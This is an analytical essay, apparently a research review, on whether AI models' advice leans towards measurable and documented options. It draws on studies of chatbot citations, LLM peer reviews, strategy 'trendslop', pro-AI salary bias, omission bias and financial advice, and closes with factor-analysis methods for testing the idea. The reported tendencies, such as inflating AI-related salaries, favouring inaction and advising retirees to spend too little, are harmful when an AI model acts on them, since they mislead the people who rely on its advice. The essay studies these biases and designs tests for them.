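If search engines and chatbots are more likely to select pages with statistics, writers who want readers have a reason to add them. Suppose that 30% of pages about school programmes contain statistics, that a search returns only a small fraction of all pages, and that statistics cause the differences Guerra and colleagues found. The odds that a page contains statistics start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. The search multiplies these odds by 2.1 and the model's choice of which pages to cite multiplies them by 1.2, which gives 1.08, so 52% of the cited pages contain statistics. If the next writers include statistics as often as those cited pages do, the share rises to 73%, and to 87% in the round after that.

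By then, the presence of a statistic would be little evidence of whether a programme works, another example of Goodhart's law. Anyone who wanted to publicise the mentoring would have to find something about it to count. Later models would be trained on the new pages, so a preference that began in a search system could become part of the models.

The experiment with rewritten pages suggests that this loop is weaker than the calculation implies, because adding statistics to the main text brought no gain. But writers respond to what they think works. A comparison across websites can make a useless feature look useful, as it did with blocks of frequently asked questions, and a publisher who sees only that comparison will copy the feature.

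Some indirect evidence suggests that publishers adapt their pages to chatbots. Chen and Koudas describe a growing industry that advises publishers to add question blocks, summary boxes and author details. Question blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. But a single snapshot can't show whether publishers added them for chatbots, and Moore and Dunne point out that most of this advice comes from older guides to ordinary search engines. Archived copies of the same pages would be better evidence. If publishers are writing for chatbots, pages whose owners took the advice should have gained statistics faster afterwards than similar pages whose owners did not.

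### What model reviewers criticise

Scientific reviewers choose which faults to raise, so their reviews show which criteria they stress. A reader can check many complaints about validity, such as a gap in a proof or a missing comparison with an earlier method, against the paper. Checking a complaint that the idea isn't new requires knowing other people's work, and experts can disagree about how different an idea has to be to count as new.

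In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with human experts on nearly 700 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. They labelled each strength and weakness as concerning validity, novelty, clarity or impact. They used the F1 score to measure agreement between models and experts. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model raises the points that the experts raised and few others. DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama 405B all scored 0.95 when criticising validity, but 0.12, 0.12 and 0.01 respectively when criticising novelty.

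The identical scores for validity probably mean that nearly every review, whether by a human or a model, included some complaint about validity, so 0.95 is not evidence of good judgement. The low scores for novelty are more informative, because the same three models scored 0.66 when they praised novelty. They did consider novelty, but rarely criticised a paper for lacking it.

One reason may be that praise needs less knowledge. *NovBench* (2026) found that models' favourable comments on novelty came almost entirely from the methods and contributions stated in the paper itself. A model can praise an idea by repeating the paper's description of it, but it has to know of an earlier paper to call the idea old. Leniency may also have contributed, since each of the eight models in the 2025 comparison recommended rejecting fewer than 30% of these rejected papers. Leniency alone would not explain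 why complaints about validity remained and complaints about novelty did not.

Comparisons from 2026 show a less uniform gap. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers. Several models devoted a larger share of their criticism than humans did to reproducibility, or whether a paper contains enough detail for others to repeat the work. The share was 13.1 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1-mini and 11.2 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the peer-review results, this one best fits the hypothesis, because reproducibility depends largely on documentation. However, the prompt listed reproducibility among six topics for every model to assess, which may have produced some of these comments.

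Nearly all the models criticised clarity less than humans did, and for GPT-5.4 the gap was 15 points. This may be because badly organised prose is easier for a model to follow than for a tired reviewer, rather than because the models value clarity less. Across all six topics, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were closer to the human pattern than most of the other models.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with web search turned off, with human reviewers on 300 papers. It sorted the weaknesses they raised into 14 themes. Humans and models shared the theme of limited novelty. The models complained more often about missing comparisons with earlier methods. The humans complained more often about the cost of computation, so on this point they paid more attention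 to something measurable.

These three models also gave similar ratings to papers that the conference accepted as posters and to the smaller group it chose for talks, while the human ratings differed between the two groups. This might suggest that the models miss something that experts recognise but can't easily write down. But the comparison favours the humans, because reviewers' opinions helped to decide which papers got talks.

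Other comparisons find differences that have little to do with checkability. In *PeerCheck* (2026), the most prominent term in reviews by three models was "theoretical", while human reviewers put most emphasis on "methods". *NovBench* did find that GPT-4o made fewer negative and more neutral comments on novelty than human reviewers did, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

People's choices about what to delegate to models may also affect which criteria reviews stress. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the organisers of the ICML 2026 conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that either banned models or allowed limited help. The trial measured decisions, scores, confidence, length and quality, so its main results don't show whether the help moved reviews towards checkable faults. In a survey afterwards, 40.7%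 of the reviewers allowed limited help said they had used a model to check technical correctness. Respondents gave much less support to using models to judge originality or significance than to using them for editing. If reviewers ask models only to check for errors, the models' contributions will concern errors, whatever the models would have stressed on their own. Some respondents also worried that researchers would start writing papers to get better reviews from models, and the same feedback could affect web pages.

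### Separating preference from skill

Citing web pages is a weak test of whether models prefer documented sources, because a model can cite only what somebody has documented. Citations can show that a model prefers one kind of page to another, but not that it prefers a page to the head's own account. Peer review is a better test of whether models favour checkable criteria, since a reviewer is free to criticise an idea for lacking novelty. But a model may skip novelty because it lacks the skill to assess it, rather than because it prefers criteria that are easier to check.

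There is evidence for both explanations. In *PRISM* (2026), earlier work found by a search supported several models' comments on novelty about as well as it supported human reviewers' comments. The models could therefore ground the comments they made, but they may still have missed some unoriginal papers. *NovBench* found that models often missed some of the innovations in papers that had several, which points to a lack of skill. It also found that models trained on real reviews were more critical of novelty and sometimes invented faults. Models can evidently become more willing to criticise without a matching improvement in judgement.

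A simple equation separates the two:

P(criticises novelty) = P(notices the problem) × P(mentions it, having noticed)

Suppose researchers collect 100 papers that experts agree are unoriginal. They ask a model for an ordinary review of each, then ask it in a separate conversation whether anyone has published the idea before. Say that 28 of the ordinary reviews criticise novelty. If the model identifies only 30 of the papers as unoriginal when asked directly, its reviews mention nearly all the cases it can recognise, and the low number of criticisms mainly reflects its limited ability to recognise unoriginal work. If it identifies 80, its reviews leave out about two-thirds of the cases it can recognise. That would be evidence that it favours other criteria, provided that its reviews mention a larger share of the validity errors it can find.

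Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, built something close to the validity half of this test. They used one model to insert contradictions into 257 papers, producing 1,164 altered versions, and another to judge whether reviews caught them. The method works because a researcher can create a contradiction on demand and know where it is. It is much harder to take an original paper and make it unoriginal. If developers train reviewing models on faults they can insert and mark, the models will get better at finding contradictions sooner than at judging novelty. Their apparent lack of skill at judging novelty could then result from a preference for checkable criteria among the people who chose the tests.

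## Other explanations, and advice that points the other way

A model that seldom criticises novelty may just be bad at judging it. Similarly, a model's advice may lean towards numbers because they often carry more information than words. Before concluding that a model is biased towards what can be measured, researchers have to work out how much extra weight precision justifies.

### How much weight a number deserves

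Suppose that the benefits of school programmes follow a bell curve. Its variance, the prior variance, describes how much programmes differ before anyone has evidence about a particular one. Suppose also that a report about a programme equals its true benefit plus a random error that follows another bell curve, whose variance is the noise variance. Bayes' theorem then gives the best estimate of the benefit:

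estimate = average + w × (report − average)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If the prior variance is 1, a published figure with a noise variance of 0.25 should get a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8. A phrase such as "they do much better", with a noise variance of 1, should get 0.5. If each report puts its programme one unit above average, the adviser should expect 0.8 units of extra benefit from the programme with the figure and 0.5 from the other, and should recommend the first. In this example, figures should get 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times the weight of phrases, and only the excess over that ratio counts as a tilt. If a model's choices imply a ratio of 1.8, it gives figures an eighth too much weight relative to phrases.

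An experimenter could estimate the noise in phrases by having some teachers describe programmes with known results and asking others to guess the results from the descriptions. When a phrase and a number carry the same information, precision is no reason to treat them differently. Precision therefore can't explain the format effect that Chang and colleagues found in people, because the participants could see which percentage each phrase stood for.

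A figure also has to measure the right thing. A trial with thousands of pupils can measure test scores very precisely, but if the school wants confident pupils, the noise must include the gap between scores and confidence. If that gap adds 1 to the noise variance of 0.25, the figure's weight drops to 1/2.25, or about 0.44. This is less than the phrase's weight of 0.5 if the phrase describes confidence directly.

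Poor results can show whether a model favours figures for their precision or favours any option that has one. If both reports put their programmes one unit below average, the adviser should estimate the programme with a figure at 0.8 units below and the one described only by a phrase at 0.5 below, and so recommend the second. A model that still recommended the first would be rewarding it for having a figure. A model could also give too much weight to all figures, good or bad, which would make it too harsh on measured programmes that did poorly. These errors might cancel out over many programmes, but tutoring companies have little reason to publish their failures. If nearly all published figures are favourable, giving them too much weight helps measured options almost as reliably as rewarding options for having a figure.

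The uncertainty that remains after reading a report is the prior variance times (1 − w), which is 0.2 for the figure and 0.5 for the phrase. That difference favours the measured programme at a school that can't risk a failure. But a school that can try a programme for a term and drop it has a reason to prefer the less certain one, which is more likely to turn out excellent. The prompt in an experiment should therefore specify whether the decision is reversible.

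### Strategy advice that favours what is hard to measure

The best-known evidence against a general tilt comes from business. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made models choose between opposing strategies in seven areas. "Trendslop" is their term for advice that follows management fashion rather than a company's circumstances. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers varied the type of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate, and sometimes asked for pros and cons instead of asking an open question.

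In most areas the models kept choosing the same side. They favoured selling something distinctive (differentiation) over selling a standard product at low cost. They also favoured using technology to help workers (augmentation) over using it to replace them (automation), and long-term aims over short-term ones. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that they favoured collaboration too. Better prompts and more detail about the company had only a limited effect.

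Most of these preferences are the opposite of what we would expect if AI advice favoured legible options. A company that competes on cost can follow its progress in its accounts, while the value of a distinctive brand is harder to measure. Automation saves a known amount in wages, but managers have to judge how much a new tool improves people's work. Short-term results arrive within months, while long-term ones may arrive after the people who chose the strategy have left. Collaboration is a less clear case, because market share won from a rival is easier to measure than trust between partners, but partners usually sign a contract, which an outsider can read.

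Results in the other three areas are mixed. The returns from exploitation, which means making the most of existing products, are easier to measure than those from exploring new ones. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that ChatGPT tended towards exploration and other models towards exploitation. The models also reportedly favoured decentralised organisation, which gives head office less information, and incremental innovation, whose results are easier to measure than those of radical innovation. On this reading, five of the seven results go against the hypothesis, one supports it and one depends on the model.

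Romasanta and colleagues' simpler explanation is that models repeat the language that business writers approve of. "Augmentation" and "collaboration" sound progressive, while "commodification" sounds like a failure. This also fits the idea that a tilt learned from training text would vary by field, since management writers praise vision and medical writers praise trials.

The options had loaded names, so the models may have been reacting to the names rather than to the strategies. A follow-up could describe commodification as "selling a reliable product at the lowest price in the market" and see whether more models choose it. A preference for long-term aims is also not necessarily a mistake. The evidence of a fault is that the advice barely changed between companies with different needs. Forcing the models to choose one strategy may also exaggerate the preference users would see, because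 the models often recommended both when allowed to. Romasanta and colleagues consider such hybrids risky for a company, but a hybrid may be sensible for a school that can divide its budget between tutoring and mentoring.

*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication, suggests that context matters more than the original study found. It covers 240 runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the seven areas. Adding details of a specific organisation could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. When told to argue for the less fashionable side, Claude failed to do so 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5%. Claude resisted most when told to argue for aggressive competition, which could mean that it had learned in training to value cooperation, rather than that it was copying business language. These percentages are rough, because the study used three versions of the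 prompt and there were only about ten runs for each combination of model, area and prompt.

### Favouring AI

Some tendencies in AI advice concern a particular subject, such as AI itself, rather than a kind of evidence. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for their top five careers, fields of study, investments and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. That alone doesn't show a bias, because AI may be one of the best options. Every prompt also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and other research has found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

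The researchers checked the models' salary estimates against US labour records. They used 495 pairs of jobs, matched on occupation, state, industry, year and other details, in which only one job had an AI-related title. The models estimated a salary for each job's details under both titles, and the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.66% more, so part of the increase was justified. Dividing 1.1017 by 1.0266 leaves an excess of 7.32%, the same kind of correction as comparing a ratio of 1.8 with the justified 1.6.

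In a third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials particular college programmes had awarded. Their estimates were 28% more inflated for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and degree experiments.

Legibility can't explain the effect of the job title, since only the title changed and a salary is equally measurable under either one. But a bias towards AI could easily look like a preference for legible options. If the tutoring company advertises an AI tutor, a model may recommend the scheme because of the AI but cite the published gains as its reason.

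### Caution and prudence

A cautious adviser can also appear to favour documented options, because they are often safer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, four models and 285 people considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models were more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a measurement of this bias at 45 percentage points for models and 5 for people.

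The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate. An experiment on the head teacher's choice would therefore have to ask half the time whether the school should fund the tutoring and half the time whether it should turn it down.

If the school already runs the mentoring, a cautious model would tend to advise keeping it, while a model biased towards options that can be measured, documented and standardised would tend to advise replacing it with the tutoring. If the school already runs the tutoring, both models would tend to advise keeping it, so their advice wouldn't distinguish caution from bias. An experimenter should therefore vary which programme is already in place.

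Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in Llama 3.1 and found both in the version trained to be a chatbot but not in the pretrained version. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training, whereas Romasanta and colleagues propose that models pick up trendslop from fashionable language in the text they are trained on. However, Llama is only one family of models, and the business study did not compare pretrained models with chatbots.

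In financial advice, prudence can be hard to distinguish from a preference for rules. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a study in which Tim de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for advice. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash throughout their lives. The models mostly gave textbook advice: spend less while working, build up a reserve, invest in shares and move to safer investments later in life. They mentioned liquidity, or how easily savings can be turned into cash, in 83% of their answers, although only 6% of users had raised it.

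This was better than what many people do on their own. But the models also told retirees to draw down their savings too slowly, often by following the standard rule of withdrawing 3–4% a year. The models may have favoured a uniform rule over a person's circumstances, as the hypothesis predicts. Or they may just have favoured low spending, because the rule itself is cautious. A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving the model a standard rule that recommends spending more and an informal reason to spend less.

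The study also found a harm that came from missing information rather than from a tilt in the model's preferences. People with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation in their requests. They received less personalised advice, and following it left them nearly $50,000 poorer by the age of 60. The same could happen to a head who struggles to describe her mentors. Fixing the model's preferences wouldn't help her, but it might help if the model asked her more questions.

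### Models that disagree with one another

A general tilt towards measurable, documented and standardised options would be less plausible if different models leaned in opposite directions. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* reports a test of eight models on one workplace dilemma, in which a colleague in a responsible job may be impaired. The models had to choose between handling the problem informally and reporting it through official channels. The official route is the more documented and standardised option. ChatGPT grounded its advice in company policy, and DeepSeek stressed liability. Mistral never recommended the official route in the main test, even when patients or passengers might have been in danger.

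The researchers also varied whether the adviser had a formal duty to report the colleague. Once the level of risk was clear, adding the duty made little difference, and the danger of physical harm had the largest effect on the models' advice. This is evidence against a strong preference for rules, at least in this dilemma. But turning on Mistral's reasoning in a high-stakes aviation case changed its advice from informal handling to immediate reporting. This could mean that written reasoning favours official procedures, or that reasoning helped the model recognise the risk of a crash.

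Affonso's main results concern games, but they show how much one tendency can vary between models. He had 25 models play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The models performed similarly, however, on tasks that required players to coordinate.

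Most models may share a legibility tilt if it resembles coordination. But if it resembles cooperation, we can infer little about one developer's model from a result for another's, and the result may not even hold for the next version of the same model. The games also suggest that a model's recommendations are a poor guide to how it will act. The models generally recommended collaboration in the business study, but some hardly ever cooperated in the games. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different versions of some models.

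### Choices that would separate the explanations

Familiarity is another possible explanation, since a model may recommend whatever its training text mentions most. That is often, but not always, the best-documented option. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) compared a well-known brand with an invented one that had identical specifications, then added marketing claims to the invented brand's description. Claims that imitated evidence, such as clinical trials or users' testimonials, overcame the known brand's advantage 50–73% of the time. Sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, did so about 10–13% of the time.

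The success of the clinical-trial claims fits a preference for what can be measured, documented and standardised. But testimonials were in the same successful group, and they are informal reports with no common scale. A preference for anything that sounds like credible evidence would explain both. Claims of authority also had limits, since one of the three models responded to moderate ones 55% of the time and to aggressive ones only 8.8%.

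The table lists choices for which a legibility tilt and a rival explanation predict different answers. The evidence should support both options equally, except where it is described as poor.

| Choice | A legibility tilt favours | The rival favours |
|---|---|---|
| A cost-cutting plan with countable savings, or a plan to build a "collaborative culture" | Cost-cutting | Approved language: collaborative culture |
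| Two programmes with equally poor reports, one from a large trial and one from a colleague's vague remark | The programme with the trial | Precision: the programme with the remark |
| Keeping an informal mentoring scheme, or replacing it with a measured tutoring scheme | Replacing it | Caution: keeping it |
| A reading scheme with published results, or a new AI tutor that only one teacher has tried | The reading scheme | Pro-AI bias: the AI tutor |
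| A famous brand that friends recommend, or an unknown brand with laboratory tests | The unknown brand | Familiarity: the famous brand |
| A standard rule that tells a retiree to spend more, or a personal reason to save | Spending more | Prudence: saving |

Several explanations could be true at once, so one choice can't settle the matter. A researcher could collect hundreds of choices, rate the options on each property and fit an equation to the model's answers:

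log-odds of choosing A = a + b₁L + b₂F + b₃C + b₄K

L is how much more legible option A is than option B. F, C and K are the corresponding differences in fashionable language, caution and familiarity, and the constant a allows for a tendency to choose the option listed first. The researcher could add a term for AI in the same way. If b₁ is clearly above zero with the other terms included, legibility has an effect that fashion, caution and familiarity don't explain. The equation can't correct for unequal evidence, which the researcher has to control when writing the options.

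This works only if the properties don't always occur together. Let R² be the share of the variation in L that the other ratings can predict. The variance of the estimate of b₁ is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if L were unrelated to the other ratings. With an R² of 0.8, the researcher needs about five times as many choices for the same precision. With an R² of 0.1, the researcher needs about 11% more. Choices like those in the table keep R² low because they pair a legible option with one that has the rival's advantage.

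### Preventing "legible" from fitting every result

A defender of the hypothesis could reinterpret most of the results that contradict it as support. A long-term strategy comes with a five-year plan, which is a document. Collaboration comes with a contract, and customer surveys measure the value of a brand. Even the bias towards AI might count as support, because technology produces data. If people can decide what is legible after seeing what a model chose, no result can refute the hypothesis. The same objection applies to critics, who can find reasons to call differentiation or augmentation unmeasurable once they know that models prefer them.

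The remedy is to have the options rated by people who haven't seen the models' answers and, ideally, don't know the hypothesis. They would rate separately how measurable, documentable and standardisable each option is. For example, a contract would make collaboration more documentable but not more measurable. Before running the models, the researchers should decide how to combine the ratings and handle disagreements between raters.

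Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, show that people can agree on ratings of this general kind. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, identified the value behind each option and grouped the values under four headings. Two of the researchers independently sorted 458 of the values and agreed on 423, or 92.4%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so they also reported Cohen's kappa:

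κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their κ was 0.896, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters may find legibility harder to judge than values such as security or friendship, and a low κ for legibility would suggest that the concept is too vague to test.

The same dilemmas could provide an inexpensive first test. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. This doesn't by itself show a preference for measurable options, because personal growth and friendship are both hard to count, and "growth" might mean a promotion with a higher salary in one dilemma and a year of travel in another. Chen and colleagues have released the dilemmas and the models' choices. New raters could score a random sample of the options for legibility without seeing those choices, and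 researchers could then check whether the models chose the more legible option more often than the other ratings would predict.

Rating thousands of options by hand is expensive, and a model could do most of it. Trabelsi and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to decide which job titles were AI-related. An expert who couldn't see its labels agreed with 190 of 200. Qwen was also one of the 11 models they tested, so they repeated the main salary comparison without it, and the estimated bias barely changed, from 7.52 to 7.71 percentage points. A test of legibility would need both checks, because a model that favours legible options might also misjudge which options are legible.

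Even with blind ratings, researchers can choose which dilemmas to include, and a set dominated by medicine could give a different answer from one dominated by business. So they should decide in advance which fields to include and what result would count as failure. If b₁ were positive in medicine but zero or negative in business, hiring and personal advice, the claim of a general tilt would fail. The claim that the tilt exists only in medicine would then be a new hypothesis, and researchers would need new dilemmas to test it.

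## Testing whether many tendencies share one statistical factor

Suppose a researcher found that legibility swayed a model's choices in medicine, business, hiring and personal advice, even after allowing for fashion, caution and familiarity. The model would lean the same way in all four fields, but the lean could have a different source in each. To look for a single source, the researcher has to measure many tendencies in many models and check whether models that lean unusually far in one field also do so in the others.

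### Building the battery

A reasonable battery might test 20 tendencies, four from each of five fields such as shopping, hiring, medicine, education and personal advice. Each tendency needs dozens of scenarios. Both options in a scenario should carry the same information, as in a format-swap test.

Blind raters then judge which option is more legible, and by how much, and the researcher publishes their judgements before running the models. A positive score always means a lean towards the legible option, and nobody may reverse the sign of a tendency that comes out negative. The signs must stay fixed because a statistical factor can connect tendencies whether they point the same way or opposite ways. If the models that leaned most towards high ratings also leaned most against certificates, the two tendencies would share a factor, but it wouldn't be a legibility tilt.

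The order and labels of the options need as much care as their content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire designed for people. Some items run forwards, such as "I worry about things", and others run in reverse, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the worrying and disagree with the cool. The researchers describe each answer with this equation:

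answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, k is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, and b is a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Respondents' average answers to the forward and reversed items should correlate negatively if they differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in b. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Across the five traits tested, b accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The pull was weaker in the most capable models but still present.

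The equivalent in an advice battery is a preference for whichever option is labelled A. Suppose a model picks A 70 times in 100 when A is the legible option, and 60 times in 100 when B is. It has picked the legible option 70 times and then 40 times, an average of 55, so its tilt towards legibility is 5 points. It has picked A an average of 65 times, so its pull towards A is 15 points. A battery that always labelled the legible option A would have reported a tilt of 20 points. If a battery did the same for all 20 of its tendencies, and models differed in their pull towards A, the tendencies would correlate with one another and the researcher would find a strong factor that reflected the pull towards A rather than legibility.

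### One model is enough to show a common sign

To test for a common sign, the researcher only has to average one model's 20 signed tilts. If the average is 2 points and the tilts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average is 4/√20, or about 0.9 points. The average is then a little more than two standard errors above zero. A model whose tilts centred on zero would produce an average at least this far from zero about 4% of the time. Repeating the same questions would improve the test very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from sampling only 20 kinds of decision.

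Testing for a common cause needs evidence other than correlations across models, because a lean that every model shares equally leaves no correlations to analyse. The tendencies can also correlate strongly when the average lean is zero, as would happen if half the models leaned towards legible options everywhere and the other half leaned away from them everywhere.

### The one-factor model

The simplest statistical account of a common cause is the one-factor model:

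tendency = loading × factor + noise

The factor is a latent variable, a number that differs between AI models and that nobody observes directly. Each tendency has a loading, which measures how closely it follows the factor. Noise covers everything specific to that tendency, including both chance and an AI model's lasting quirks. The tendencies and the factor are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across AI models.

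In a one-factor model, the noise in one tendency is unrelated to the noise in any other, so two tendencies correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings (Shalizi, 2016, *Factor Models*). As an invented example, four tendencies could have loadings of 0.8 for a preference for high ratings, 0.6 for certificates, 0.5 for treatments with trial data and 0.4 for school programmes with test scores.

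| | Certificates | Trials | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Certificates | | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Trials | | | 0.20 |

Number the tendencies 1 to 4 and write r₁₂ for the correlation between tendencies 1 and 2. The four can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the product of all four loadings:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096

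r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096

The test needs at least four tendencies. Three tendencies have three correlations and three loadings, so a researcher can usually find loadings that fit exactly. Four have six correlations but only four loadings, so the data can contradict the model. For example, if the preferences for certificates and for trials also shared a second source, such as documents written by professional bodies, their correlation might rise from 0.30 to 0.45. The last product would become 0.144 while the others stayed at 0.096, and no set of loadings for a single factor could produce that.

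In real data, the three products will differ by chance because the correlations are estimated imprecisely. With 50 unrelated AI models, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true one from about 0.02 to 0.53. A battery of 20 tendencies also contains 4,845 sets of four, so researchers usually fit 20 loadings to all 190 correlations at once and test the overall fit. The course notes *Factor Analysis* explain that this amounts to testing all the four-way equations together, and that a good fit still doesn't confirm the factor, because other statistical models can have the same implications.

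### Why passing the test is not proof

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The four-way equations held approximately in his data when he left out music, and he concluded that a single general intelligence, now known as g, must exist. Shalizi calls that inference fallacious. When later researchers used larger sets of tests, the equations failed by more than chance could explain, and psychologists responded by adding more factors.

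The share of variation that a factor accounts for is even weaker evidence for it. According to *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), any set of variables that all correlate positively will appear to have a general factor, as a matter of algebra. In the essay's thousand simulations of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variation on average. In one run it described 56%, and leaving out the test that fitted worst raised this to 68%. A researcher could make a legibility factor look stronger in the same way by dropping the tendencies that didn't seem to belong, which is another reason to fix the battery in advance.

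Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the same correlations can arise without any general factor. In his model, the mind has many independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. The AI equivalent would be hundreds of small, unrelated habits, such as favouring round numbers or official-sounding names, with each piece of advice drawing on some of them.

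The algebra is short if the habits are equally strong and each tendency is simply the sum of the habits it uses. Let there be N habits, and let two tendencies use a and b of them. They share ab/N habits on average. Their correlation is the number shared divided by √(ab), which gives

r = √(a/N) × √(b/N)

This is a product of two numbers, one for each tendency, as in the one-factor model. Tendencies that used 320, 180, 125 and 80 of 500 habits would on average have the correlations in the table above. The first two would share about 115 habits, so their correlation would be about 115/√(320 × 180), or 0.48. The four-way equations would hold, although no habit mattered more than any other. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a version in which 2,766 independent abilities look like one factor.

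Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and points out that Thomson himself did not offer it as an accurate picture of the mind. This argument has some merit, since the sum of the 500 habits behaves just like a general factor. But *Measuring mental capacity*, which finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, also stresses that they imply very different things about how the brain works. The difference would matter to a developer too, because removing a single shared source would change all the tendencies, while removing one of 500 habits would change almost nothing.

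*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests in its notes that the geometry of scores might distinguish a one-factor model from Thomson's model where correlations cannot. Without noise, every AI model's set of scores would lie on a single straight line under the one-factor model, but could lie anywhere under Thomson's. This test would be difficult to apply to AI. Researchers can average out chance by asking an AI model thousands of questions, but its lasting quirks would still pull its scores off the line even if one factor existed.

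The tendencies could also reinforce one another. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) proposed that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, write the growth of ability i as

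dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

The first term makes the ability xᵢ grow at a rate set by aᵢ and level off at a limit, Kᵢ. The sum adds the growth contributed by every other ability xⱼ, with strength Mᵢⱼ. People's limits for different abilities are unrelated, so there is no general source of talent, but the abilities still become correlated. If all the Mᵢⱼ are equal, the correlations have exactly the same pattern as in a one-factor model with equal loadings.

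Something similar could happen in training. A model that learned to cite figures in medical answers might start citing them in answers about hiring, receive a higher score for it, and then do it more in both. This is speculation, but a developer could check it by running the battery on copies of the model saved at different stages. Mutual reinforcement would make the correlations grow during training. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for such growth in test results from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor became only slightly stronger up to the age of about ten, and much of that increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests given at each age. The study therefore failed to confirm the theory, though the paper lists important limitations.

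Even if the 20 tendencies were correlated because they reinforce one another, their average could still be useful. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast a set of thermometers, whose readings rise together because the temperature causes them, with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing it. A school could use a legibility score as an index when deciding which AI model to consult, but a developer hoping to remove the tilt with one change would need the score to reflect a common cause of the tendencies.

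### How weakly human biases correlate

The best-known human errors of judgement hardly correlate, whereas Spearman began with strong positive correlations. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) measured eight of these errors in 157 students, including anchoring (being pulled towards a number seen beforehand) and the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something only because one has already invested in it). The highest correlation was 0.22, and two factors together accounted for 22% of the variation.

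Part of the reason may be that the measures were poor. An unreliable measure weakens every correlation it enters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A reliability of 1 means no measurement error. Berthet's measure of framing, the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, had a reliability of 0.15, and the measure of sunk cost had 0.35. At those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would have appeared as about 0.11. Measurement error shrinks all the products in the four-way test in the same proportion, so equations that hold for the true correlations still hold for the measured ones, but violations are harder to detect.

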